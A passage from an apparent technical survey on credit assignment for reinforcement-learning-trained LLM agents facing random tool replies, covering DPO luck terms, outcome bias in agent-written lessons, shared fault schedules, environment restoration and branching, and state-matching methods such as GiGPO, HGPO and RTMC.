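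Pan and Schölkopf instead fit *A*, *B* and *V* together. To keep *B* from absorbing the effect of the agent's actions, they require it to average to zero over the possible replies, so they also have to estimate how likely each reply is. Their first version did this by learning to generate the observations. The 2026 version sorts possible outcomes into a few categories, which takes much less computation. On 47 Atari games, the later method performed about as well as Rainbow, an established algorithm, with a tenth of the data. Both papers tested the approach on video games, where replies are images from a fixed program, so we don't yet know whether a model could predict the replies of web pages and users well enough.

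### Noise that averages out and errors that remain

In the two-tool example, chance made the credit noisier but left its average correct. The same is true of the basic policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean reward of the other attempts in the group. Sakib shows that the usual argument for baselines still applies when tools are random, even if all the attempts in a group face the same random events. With these estimators, a trainer can average out the effects of luck by using more data.

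For other estimators, more data doesn't help, because chance changes what they measure. One example is Math-Shepherd's hard label, which marks a step as good if any completion succeeds. With eight completions that each call the tool afresh, at least one succeeds 99.998% of the time after the agent chooses tool A and 99.6% of the time after it chooses tool B. The labels would almost always mark both choices as good, hiding a 24-percentage-point difference in success rates that soft labels would preserve.

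Training on data from a different policy can cause a similar problem. If a trainer fits advantages to old episodes without the luck terms, later actions may get credit for an earlier lucky reply. In Pan and Schölkopf's experiments on simplified Atari games, leaving out such corrections sometimes led to worse policies.

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much weight each prompt gets. Random tool replies change these weights further because they affect how often a group contains both successes and failures.

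### Preference training with random replies

Preference training is a clear case of a changed target. It learns from pairs of attempts at the same prompt, each pair labeled with the attempt a person or program preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy on these pairs without training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that the resulting model also provides credit for individual tokens.

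DPO aims for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Let β be the weight of the penalty. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest expected reward, net of penalties, that any policy can achieve from *s*, and let *Q*\*(*s*,*a*) be the corresponding amount after action *a*. The best policy π\* then satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)$$

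The right-hand side is an advantage, so one can read a token's credit directly from two probabilities. For written text, *Q*\* is the immediate reward plus *V*\* of the next state. One can substitute this and add up all the tokens of an answer, and the intermediate values cancel as before. Writing $\ell_t$ for the left-hand side above, the total reward is

$$R=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t \ell_t$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of preferences, the probability of preferring one attempt to another depends on the difference between their rewards. The model passes this difference through the logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers to the same prompt have the same starting value, so *V*\*(*s*₀) cancels in the difference. What remains depends only on token probabilities, which the trainer can compute.

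Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and altered the salary and seniority. The token credits from a DPO-trained model changed at both errors and little elsewhere. This was a single qualitative example with a small model, but the researchers suggested that DPO on full trajectories could also train agents that browse the web.

When replies are random, however, *Q*\* contains the average value of the next state, whereas the episode continues from one particular state. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive what is left over when the sum runs over an episode with tool calls:

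$$R=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t \ell_t+\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

The last sum consists of luck terms, defined for the best policy instead of the current one. Two attempts at the same prompt usually have different luck, so these terms don't cancel. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the sum is at most four times the square root of the terms' total variance.

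Suppose a coding agent can free up disk space with a careful command, which always scores 0, or a quick one. The quick command scores +1 nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it deletes important files and scores −20. Its average score is −1.1, so the careful command is better. But the quick command usually looks slightly better in a direct comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model implies that a judge would prefer it with probability 0.9 × 0.73, or about 66%, since the disasters add almost nothing to that probability. If β is 1 and the reference model chooses each command half the time, the best policy uses the quick command 25% of the time. DPO without the luck terms produces a policy that uses it about 66% of the time, however many pairs the trainer collects.

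The error comes from the logistic function, which has nearly the same value for a loss of 20 points as for a loss of 5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the function is nearly a straight line over that range and the error is small. In the two-tool example, the fitted difference between the tools would be about 0.22 instead of 0.24. The problem therefore matters most for agents that can occasionally do great harm.

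Xiong and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a deterministic tool. Their agents solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, and the same code normally produces the same output. All the luck terms are then zero, so the trainer can apply the DPO loss to only the agent's tokens. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH from 46.1% to 51.2%. They warn that the same loss is biased for conversations with people or other models. They propose training a value model to estimate the luck terms and including these estimates in each comparison, but left this for future research. It would also give up much of DPO's simplicity, since the method would again need something like a critic.

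### Lessons from a single outcome

A person or model who reviews an episode after learning how it ended may confuse luck with skill. People judge the same decision more harshly if it happened to turn out badly, an error psychologists call outcome bias. Some agents improve without any change to their parameters by writing lessons for their own later use. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether language models pass on this kind of error in such lessons.

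The study used 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs for each tool, the better one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A new session of the same model then read the log, the previous run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki registered the analysis before collecting 90,084 answers from 11 models.

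After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% in both controls, one of which replaced the lesson with an irrelevant fact and the other with a lesson from a successful run. Every session had the same log and the same information about the failure, so the lesson contained no new evidence about the tools.

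Some of these choices were defensible. In half of the tasks, the log had no note that failures were independent, so an agent might reasonably have suspected that the better tool was still broken. In those tasks, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by 18 percentage points, after subtracting the corresponding effect following a success. In the other half, the log included the note, so the agent had no reason to treat one failure as evidence about the next run, and the increase was about 4 points.

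After a lesson from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Lucky successes of the worse tool had little effect on later choices, perhaps because the log made it obvious which tool was better.

Better instructions reduced the problem. Instructions to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5%. A second version, which used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither version worked for every model. With Mistral Large 4, the rate was 16.9% under the original instructions, 18.4% under the first version and 15.2% under the second.

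The experiment tested one lesson at a time in artificial tasks, without training a model or having one run a tool. But some credit methods ask a model to grade each turn of an episode after the final result is known. If the grader treats a chance failure as evidence of a bad decision, training would carry that mistake into the policy's parameters. It seems sensible to give such graders the tools' reliability records and, where possible, to hide the outcome from them.

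### Giving every attempt the same luck

A trainer who controls the environment can also expose all the attempts in a group to the same random events. The trainer then compares attempts that faced the same timeouts and outages, so luck is less likely to make a bad decision score higher than a good one.

Simulation researchers have used this technique, called common random numbers, since at least the 1950s. It works because of the formula for the variance of a difference:

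$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Shared random events make the two results rise and fall together. The covariance is then positive, and the difference varies less.

Reusing the same random seed isn't enough to expose two agents to the same tool faults. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why, using a simulated epidemic. A program normally draws its random numbers in order from a fixed sequence. If one scenario adds a vaccine, the program draws extra numbers to determine whether the vaccine works, so every later event gets a different number than it would have without the vaccine, even if the vaccine is a placebo. Similarly, if one agent makes an extra tool call, all its later calls would get different faults. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number from the seed and an identifier for the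 event, so that the same event always gets the same number.

Sakib applied this idea to groups of agent attempts. The identifier of a tool call consists of the tool, the record it concerns and how many times the agent has already made that call. It leaves out free text, so an agent can't avoid a fault by rewording its request. All eight attempts in a group share one schedule of faults, and each new group gets a new schedule. Attempts can still unfold differently, because an agent that waits or retries runs into different parts of the schedule.

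The benefit depends on how much of the variation in reward comes from the schedule. For one task and one policy, the variance of the reward splits into a part $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}$, which reflects how the average reward changes from schedule to schedule, and a part $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}$, which is the variation among attempts under the same schedule. Sakib calls the first part's proportion of the total the luck share:

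$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}}$$

Using a shared schedule instead of separate ones reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards by the fraction λ, from $2(\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}})$ to $2\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}$.

To measure the luck share, a trainer draws eight schedules and runs the agent eight times under each, which gives a table of 64 rewards with one row per schedule. The average variance within the rows estimates $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}$. The row averages would differ somewhat even if the schedules had no effect, so the trainer estimates $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}$ by subtracting one eighth of $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}$ from the variance of the row averages and replacing any negative result with zero. Because of this replacement, the estimated luck share averages about 0.03 even when there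 is no luck.

The luck share can understate how much luck matters. In the two-tool example, the luck of the reply accounts for 26% of the variance in reward, but the luck share is only 13% if the two tools fail independently and everything after the call depends on the agent's own choices. This is because a shared schedule cancels luck only between attempts that call the same tool. An attempt that calls A and one that calls B face different faults even under the same schedule.

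### What shared luck did in training

Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-2B, to handle requests such as refunds and address changes in the simulated back office. A program compared the final records with the correct ones. During training, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, and about three quarters of episodes included at least one. Three training runs used shared fault schedules and three used separate ones, all with the same tasks and number of attempts.

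The luck share was between 0.33 and 0.38 at the start of training, so shared schedules removed about a third of the variance in reward differences. The luck share rose to between 0.44 and 0.53 by the end of training.

Before all but one of the runs, Sakib had registered what would count as faster learning. Shared schedules had to raise the success rate, averaged over training, by at least 3 percentage points on average and by some amount in every pair of runs.

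| Success rate | Shared schedule | Separate schedules | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, average over training | 62.9% | 59.2% | +3.7 |
| Tool faults, end of training | 66.8% | 61.8% | +5.1 |
| Grader errors, average over training | 86.4% | 86.2% | +0.3 |
| Grader errors, end of training | 89.4% | 88.0% | +1.4 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. With tool faults, the average gain was large enough, but one of the three pairs showed a difference of −0.2 points, so the result missed the criterion. The 95% interval for the average gain also included zero. Final success was higher with shared schedules in all three pairs, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. This is encouraging, but there are only three pairs and their results vary too much to establish how large the benefit is, or to rule out that it is close to zero.

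The other experiment left the tools alone but gave the grader a 10% chance of marking each correct result as a failure. Such random errors only shrink the average gradient by a tenth, whereas consistently rejecting certain correct answers would change its direction. But random errors also add noise. A group of eight correct attempts should provide no learning signal, yet independent grading errors create a false one in 57% of such groups. If only one attempt is marked wrong, its advantage after division by the standard deviation is −2.47, and the others each get +0.35.

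With a shared draw, the grader accepts or rejects all the correct attempts in a group together, so these false contrasts disappear. In training, they occurred in 55.8% of all-correct groups with separate draws and in none with shared draws. Yet sharing draws hardly changed success over the course of training, and the result missed the registered criterion by a wide margin.

A less noisy comparison of rewards doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient. Sakib constructed a case with two equally likely actions, one earning a reward of 1 and the other 0, and a grader that rejects 10% of successes. In groups of eight, drawing the grader's error once for the whole group instead of separately for each attempt lowers the variance of reward differences by 9% but makes the variance of the gradient 2.2 times as large. Almost every group would produce a useful gradient if the grader made no mistakes. Separate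 errors remove part of a group's signal, while a shared error removes all of it, so the gradient is either full size or zero.

For grader errors of this type, Sakib also derived the exact difference in gradient variance between the two designs:

$$q(1-q)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\sum_i u_i\big\|^2-\sum_i\|u_i\|^2\Big]$$

Here *q* is the error rate, and $u_i$ is attempt *i*'s contribution to the gradient that the group would produce with a perfect grader. A failed attempt contributes nothing. A successful one contributes the gradient of its log-probability minus the group's average gradient, divided by the number of attempts. A shared draw reduces the variance if the expression is negative, which happens when the successful attempts' gradients point in many different directions and largely cancel. Sharing the draw increases the variance when those gradients mostly point in similar directions,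 as in the two-action case.

The trained agent was in the favorable situation. At eight checkpoints from two of the training runs with tool faults, sharing lowered the variance of the simplest gradient estimate by 21% to 30% for grader errors and by 40% to 63% for tool faults. An estimate closer to the one used in training also improved in 15 of 16 measurements. However, most of these checkpoints came from the run whose pair had shown no gain in average success, so lower gradient variance evidently didn't lead directly to faster learning.

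Sharing a schedule also has drawbacks. With tool faults, all eight attempts received the same reward in 52% to 54% of the groups with shared schedules, so those groups produced no gradient. This happened in about 13% of the groups with separate schedules. Presumably an outage in an essential tool often made all eight attempts fail. The agent also encountered one eighth as many different schedules. This didn't measurably hurt its performance on two types of fault it had never seen in training, but the result might differ with a wider range of faults.

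All of this evidence comes from one small model trained for 100 steps in one simulator. Sakib had adjusted the faults to make luck matter, after an early version of the simulator had a luck share of only 0.03. Repeating one of the grader-error runs on different hardware changed its average success by 5 points, far more than the effect under study. The method also requires control over the random events, which a trainer has in a simulator but not on a live website or with human users. With that control, measuring the luck share on a few tasks is an easy first test, since a shared schedule can help little if the luck share is close to zero.

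## Restarting an agent from the middle of an episode

VinePPO estimates the value of a half-written solution by having the model finish it several times. Doing this for an agent means returning to the middle of an episode, for example to just before its twelfth tool call, and letting it continue from there. The trainer needs only the text so far to restart a written solution, but an agent may also have edited files, started programs and logged in to websites, and the trainer would have to restore all of that too.

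### Three ways to return to an earlier point

Re-feeding means giving the model the earlier text again as a new prompt. This restores what the agent has read and written, but not the state of its environment. Suppose a coding agent has edited a configuration file and started a server by turn 12. If a trainer re-feeds the transcript in a fresh sandbox, the agent will probably send the server a request, which will fail because no server is running. The continuation then measures how well the agent copes with a transcript that contradicts its sandbox, rather than the value of turn 12.

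A trainer can also resume from the model's exact decoding state. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next one. Resuming from this cache avoids the small numerical differences that feeding the text in again introduces. If the trainer also saves the state of the random number generator, the model will draw the same next token. However, saving the cache and the generator's state doesn't restore the server the agent was using.

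The third operation is restoring the environment from a saved copy, or snapshot. This recovers only what the snapshot covers. A copy of the disk includes the edited file but not the running server, which exists only in memory. A copy of the whole virtual machine includes both, but not an outside website's database.

| Operation | What it recovers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Re-feeding text | The visible history | Exact decoding state and everything outside the text |
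| Resuming the decoding state | The history and the model's stored calculations | Files, databases, sessions and other environment state |
| Restoring the environment | Whatever the snapshot covers | The model's decoding state and outside services |

The trainer has to decide separately how to set the clock and the random seeds. A login that was valid when the trainer took the snapshot may have expired an hour later, so the trainer may have to set the clock back too. Giving every branch the same random events helps when comparing two actions, as with shared fault schedules, but estimating value requires new draws, because the estimate has to average over different random outcomes. Some actions, such as sending an email to a real person, can't be undone.

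### How exact re-feeding is for pure text

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tests whether re-feeding changes credit estimates even when there is no environment to restore. A model can compute slightly different probabilities when it reads a passage all at once than when it generates the passage token by token. The two would match in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. That order changes with how the software splits up the text and which other requests it processes at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which one the model picks, and everything after it.

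The experiment used grade-school word problems from GSM8K. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Matteson selected points where the model's two most likely next tokens had similar probabilities. From each point, the model finished the solution *K* times with the token it originally chose and *K* times with the alternative. The difference between the two success rates is the estimated credit of the original token.

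Matteson made every estimate three times. The first pass resumed from the stored decoding state. The second sent the same requests again, to show how much the results vary when the method stays the same. The third cleared the cache and fed the text to the model again. All three used the same random seeds for sampling, so they would have given identical results if the arithmetic were perfectly reproducible.

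The table shows how often the sign of the estimate (positive, zero or negative) differed from its sign in the first pass. It excludes points where all three estimates were zero.

| Model and continuations per token | Changed after re-feeding | Changed in identical repeat | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 13.8 |
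| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 without random sampling | 40.2% | 13.8% | 26.5 |
| GRPO-trained 7B model, 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 26.3 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4, batch-invariant | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Re-feeding therefore changed the sign 14 to 28 percentage points more often than an identical repeat did. The difference shrinks to 7 to 21 points when counting only cases where the first estimate was nonzero, which is a fairer test because re-feeding can't then add cases of its own. The last row used batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With them, all three passes agreed at all 395 points tested, so differences in the arithmetic explain the whole effect, at least in that configuration.

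Most of the changes were small. With four continuations per token, each credit estimate is a multiple of 0.25. If three continuations succeed from the original token and two from the alternative, the credit is +0.25, and one different outcome can reduce it to zero. After re-feeding, the credit switched between positive and negative in only 0.5% to 6.2% of cases. The average shift in the main configuration was −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to +0.006), which is consistent with zero.

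Sampling error is a much larger problem than these numerical differences. If the model succeeded half the time after either of two tokens, and a trainer estimated the credit twice with four continuations per token and new random draws, the signs would differ about 71% of the time by the same measure. Re-feeding is therefore good enough for methods like VinePPO, which average over many estimates, but it is less suitable for selecting individual tokens. Matteson selected tokens with an estimated credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. The sets from resuming and re-feeding in the main configuration shared 68% of their combined members, while the sets from two identical passes shared 84%.

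The evidence comes from one type of task, one version of one inference program and points chosen because the model was uncertain. The study didn't include a second re-fed pass, so it isn't clear how much re-feeding varies between runs. Matteson has a potential conflict of interest as the developer of a tool for saving decoding states, but first recommends batch-invariant kernels, which come from someone else. Some training programs may avoid the problem by accident because they keep the cache in memory and reuse it when they receive the same text.

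### What a restored branch measures

For agents, the environment matters far more than rounding. Zhang states a condition under which restored branches give correct credit. The trainer must restore everything that affects what happens next, then run one branch with the actual action *a* and another with a reference action *a*′. Both branches must follow the same declared protocol, which specifies who continues the episode, for how long, how random events occur and how the result is scored. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of

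$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)-R(a')\mid \text{same restored state, same protocol}\big]$$

The reference and the protocol need to be declared because changing either one changes the credit. In the earlier example with two tools, choosing tool A leads to success 74% of the time and choosing tool B 50% of the time. The credit for A is +0.24 compared with B, and +0.12 compared with the agent's usual behavior of picking each tool half the time. If a stronger model finishes the episode instead, and succeeds 90% of the time after a working call and 80% after a failed one, tool A leads to success 89% of the time and tool B 85%. The credit for A over B then falls to +0.04.

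All three numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities. The policy gradient uses the advantage obtained when the current policy supplies the reference action and also finishes the episode. If a trainer uses a stronger model to finish the branches, perhaps because it succeeds more often, the result is not an estimate of that advantage.

### When the records leave the sign of credit open

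Without restored branches, a trainer cannot always work out credit from records of past episodes, however many there are. In Zhang's example, a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the action always matches it, and the reward is always 1.

Suppose human operators deal with a stuck server, and a trainer wants to learn from their logs. A status light is on in half the cases, but the logs don't mention it. The operators restart the server when the light is on and wait when it is off, which always works. The logs therefore show the same text each time, followed by a restart in half the cases and a wait in the other half, and every case ends in success.

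Two different worlds would produce exactly these logs:

| | Restart, light on | Wait, light on | Restart, light off | Wait, light off | Average effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Success | Failure | Success | Success | +0.5 |
| Second world | Success | Success | Failure | Success | −0.5 |

In the first world, restarting always works and waiting fails when the light is on. In the second, waiting always works and restarting fails when the light is off. The operators never waited with the light on or restarted with it off, and the worlds differ only in those two cases, so a trainer can't tell from the logs whether restarting is better or worse than waiting.

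Actions are easier to compare fairly when an agent generates its own training episodes. The agent sees only the text in its prompt, and its choice of action depends only on that text and random sampling. The environment's hidden state can therefore affect the choice only through the text, so a comparison of different actions that followed exactly the same prompt is fair on average.

The comparison is unfair when the agent saw something the trainer leaves out. This can happen if the trainer learns from another agent's logs, or treats two situations as the same because they look alike. The comparison also requires the agent to take each action at least sometimes. If it always responds to a certain message the same way, its records contain no examples of other responses.

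### Bad decisions and missing information

Hidden state causes another difficulty, which restoring the environment doesn't remove. An agent may fail because it chose badly or because it lacked information, and its reward is the same either way. Zhang also distinguishes a third case, in which the agent takes an action to gain information, and notes that most credit methods ignore these distinctions.

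Suppose a coding agent has time to inspect only one of two modules before fixing a bug. Given the bug report, the bug has an 80% chance of being in module A and a 20% chance of being in module B. The agent succeeds if it inspects the right one, so inspecting A is the better choice.

In an episode where the bug is in B, though, the restored environment contains that bug in every branch. Inspecting A always fails and inspecting B always succeeds, so the credit for inspecting A is −1 relative to inspecting B. In the other 80% of episodes it is +1. The average is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training on many episodes will teach the agent to inspect A. But the credit from a single episode reflects information the agent didn't have, and a person who uses it to judge the decision will be wrong in 20% of episodes.

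Now suppose the agent can first run a quick test that reveals where the bug is. Running the test raises the chance of success from 80% to 100%, so its credit relative to inspecting A immediately should be +0.2. All of this credit comes from the 20% of episodes where the bug is not in A, since the test earns zero credit in the rest. Training on too few episodes, or only on successful ones, can easily undervalue such actions. If no such test exists, the remaining failures are due to missing information, and no method of assigning credit can eliminate them.

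### The cost of branching at every turn

Restored branches are expensive for long episodes. Suppose an episode has 30 turns, and the trainer runs eight branches from each. About 15 turns remain on average, so the total is

$$30\times 8\times 15=3{,}600$$

extra turns, as many as in 120 complete episodes. At two seconds a turn, running them one after another takes two hours, whereas the original episode took one minute. A GRPO group of eight such episodes would need 16 hours.

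With enough machines, the trainer can run all 240 branches of an episode at once and finish in about a minute, plus the time to restore the snapshots. But this requires 240 copies of the environment and doesn't reduce the total work. That work grows with the square of the episode's length, because a longer episode has both more starting points and longer continuations. An episode of 60 turns would need about 14,400 extra turns.

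The easiest way to reduce the running time is to branch at fewer points. Eight branches from each of three turns would add about 360 turns, or 12 minutes if run one after another, but the three turns must be chosen well. *ASCT* (2026) describes an existing method, BPO, that branches where the model is most uncertain about what to do next. Uncertainty is only a rough guide, since an agent can be confidently wrong or uncertain between two equally good commands.

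Another way to save work is to train on the branches instead of discarding them, as SPO-tree does for written answers. *TreePS-RAG* (2026) applies this idea to agents that answer questions by searching for documents. Each point in the tree consists of some reasoning, a search and the retrieved text, and its value is the average result of the complete attempts that pass through it. Search agents are well suited to branching because a search doesn't normally change the collection of documents. If the collection and the search engine stay fixed, the text is almost the whole state, and re-feeding it is enough to restart the agent.

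*ASCT* instead uses the branches only to measure the value of possible actions. It runs alternative actions in the real workflow and follows them for several steps, but updates the policy only on decisions from the main episode. This keeps the training data in the same proportions as ordinary episodes but discards the rest of the generated text.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

A group of attempts at the same task sometimes already contains useful comparisons. For example, two shopping agents may arrive at the same page of search results and then click on different products. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents GiGPO, a method that uses these coincidences to assign credit without branching.

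GiGPO collects all the steps that start from the same environment state, within one attempt or across several. For each step, it computes the discounted return from that point on. The step's credit is its return minus the average return of the steps in the same collection, with an optional division by their standard deviation. GiGPO then adds this to the ordinary whole-episode credit from GRPO:

$$A=A_{\text{episode}}+\omega A_{\text{step}}$$

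The trainer chooses the weight ω, which was 1 in the experiments.

In one of their examples, an agent clicks on the wrong product, goes back to the results page, clicks on the right one and buys it. Another agent moves to the next page of results and never finds the product. With γ = 0.9 and the purchase one step after the final click, the wrong click has a return of 0.9³ = 0.73, the right click 0.9, and the move to the next page zero. The average is 0.54, so without dividing by the standard deviation the step credits are +0.19, +0.36 and −0.54. The order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. The right click gets more credit than the wrong one only because of the discount, so with γ = 1 GiGPO would give them equal credit.

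All of these returns come from real episodes, so the method doesn't need to restore or simulate anything. Random tool replies add noise but don't bias the comparison. The calculation takes about half a second per training iteration of roughly six minutes.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. With groups of eight attempts and a 7-billion-parameter model, the version without the standard deviation achieved a success rate of 90.2% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 75.2% on WebShop, compared with 66.1%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it achieved 86.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, and 67.4% on WebShop, compared with 56.8%. These rates are averages over three training runs, and the differences between the methods are large compared with the variation between runs. Removing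 either the episode credit or the step credit made the results clearly worse.

Both environments have relatively few states, and agents often return to them. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the states occurred more than once in a group. Early in training, over a fifth of them occurred at least ten times, partly because the untrained agent got stuck in loops. When no state occurs twice, every step credit is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

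#### Same page, different history

Two agents on the same page may know different things. For example, one has already opened the first product and found that it is the wrong size, so it moves to the next page. Another has just arrived and clicks on that product. GiGPO compares these two actions directly. This is the same problem as the unrecorded status light, because the agent's memory affects both its action and its chance of success.

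*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error by comparing GiGPO's credit with credit calculated only among steps that shared both the current state and the remembered history. GiGPO's credit differed noticeably from this stricter calculation, and whole-episode credit differed from it even more. But exact matches were rare and the matching groups were small, so using only those steps would waste most of the data and make the estimates noisy.

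Their method, HGPO, combines several levels of matching. The broadest group contains all steps with the same current state, as in GiGPO. The next requires the previous state to match as well, and so on up to *K* earlier states. HGPO calculates a step's credit within each group and takes a weighted average:

$$A=\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_kA_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}(j+1)^\alpha}$$

With *K* = 2 and α = 1, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the group with the closest match counts most. He and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on both ALFWorld and WebShop, using the same episodes and little extra time. In their theoretical argument, they add up the variances of the separate estimates as if the estimates were unrelated. But the groups are nested and share much of their data, so combining the estimates probably reduces noise less than the formula implies.

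#### Matching the progress of coding agents

Coding agents rarely reach exactly the same state, because they read files in different orders and write different commands for the same purpose. *RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) therefore reduces each state to a short signature. It lists the 100-line blocks of files the agent has looked at, a short code for each edit, and any test results. The order of the operations doesn't affect the signature. Reading a file with a dedicated tool counts as the same action as printing it with a shell command.

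RTMC then estimates *Q*(*s*,*a*) by averaging the returns of all attempts that took action *a* from state *s*, and *V*(*s*) by averaging the returns of all attempts that reached *s*. Suppose one of four attempts begins with action 1 and fails, while the other three begin with action 2 and two of them succeed. Without discounting, the value of the starting state is 0.50. Action 1 gets a credit of 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, and action 2 gets 0.67 − 0.50 = +0.17 in all three attempts, including the one that later failed.

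*Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that RTMC's credit is essentially the same as GiGPO's step credit, and the algebra largely supports this. RTMC gives every attempt that took an action the average return for that action, whereas GiGPO gives each attempt its own return, so the credits for an action add up to the same total. The results can still differ when attempts worded the action differently, because training then changes the probability of each wording by a different amount. The bigger practical difference is in how the methods determine that two states are the same.

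Even with signatures, most states occurred in only one of the eight attempts. There, *Q* equals *V* and the credit would be zero. RTMC avoids this by mixing each state's value with the group's success rate *p*, which counts as two additional visits:

$$V'(s)=\frac{n(s)\,V(s)+2p}{n(s)+2}$$

For a state with a single visit, the credit becomes *Q* − (*Q* + 2*p*)/3 = ⅔(*Q* − *p*). Apart from discounting and small step rewards, this is two thirds of the GRPO credit before scaling. RTMC is therefore a weaker version of GRPO for most states, and it compares actions only where attempts overlap.

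The published results fit this description. Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub:

| Training method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 46.8% |
| GRPO | 49.0% |
| GRPO with small step rewards | 50.4% |
| RTMC with step rewards, without mixing in *p* | 49.7% |
| RTMC with step rewards | 52.2% |

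RTMC beat GRPO by 3.2 percentage points, but it beat GRPO with the same step rewards by only 1.8 points, or nine problems. Without the mixing, the comparisons between matched states did slightly worse than GRPO with those step rewards. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its method, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The signatures may also introduce errors, because two agents can open the same files and draw different conclusions.

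### Critics that see more than the agent

During training, a critic can use information that the agent won't have later. SWEET-RL, as Zhang describes it, gives a critic the correct answer, the rest of the episode and possibly the hidden state of the environment. The critic scores the agent's turns, and the trainer uses the scores to build preference pairs for the agent, which sees only the usual text. The critic can therefore judge a turn without running any branches.

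Giving a critic access to the hidden state is useful, but it produces the same kind of credit as restoring the environment. A critic that knows the bug is in module B will give a low score to inspecting module A. This is harmless if the scores are accurate and the trainer averages them over many episodes, but it is a problem if the trainer turns each score into a label of "better" or "worse" and treats that label as a judgment of the decision.

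Showing the critic the rest of the episode is riskier because of outcome bias, where the critic may give turns good scores just because they preceded a success. A critic that sees the hidden state and the action, but nothing that happened afterwards, avoids this problem.

### Branching in a learned simulator

If restoring the real environment is too slow or impossible, a trainer can use a model to imitate it. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two language models that predict what an environment will return after an agent's action. They cover seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web search, software projects and Android phones. The team trained the models on more than 10 million recorded interactions.

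The simulator receives a description of the environment's initial state, the history of actions and replies, and the agent's latest action, then writes the next reply. For a terminal, the initial description might list the operating system, the installed packages and the free disk space. Because the simulated environment exists only as text, a trainer can return to any earlier point by giving the simulator the text up to that point. A trainer can also request specific events, such as a full disk in the middle of an installation, which would be harder to arrange on a real machine.

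Branches in a simulator estimate an action's value in the simulated environment. That estimate is correct for the real environment only if the simulator reproduces the relevant probabilities, which realistic replies don't guarantee. Suppose a simulator writes perfectly realistic error messages but makes tool A fail 50% of the time instead of 10%. The estimated success rate after choosing A falls from 74% to 50%, the same as for tool B, so the agent gets no credit for choosing the better tool. A benchmark that scores individual replies for realism could miss this error. The simulator also has to keep track of every file and setting over many turns, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

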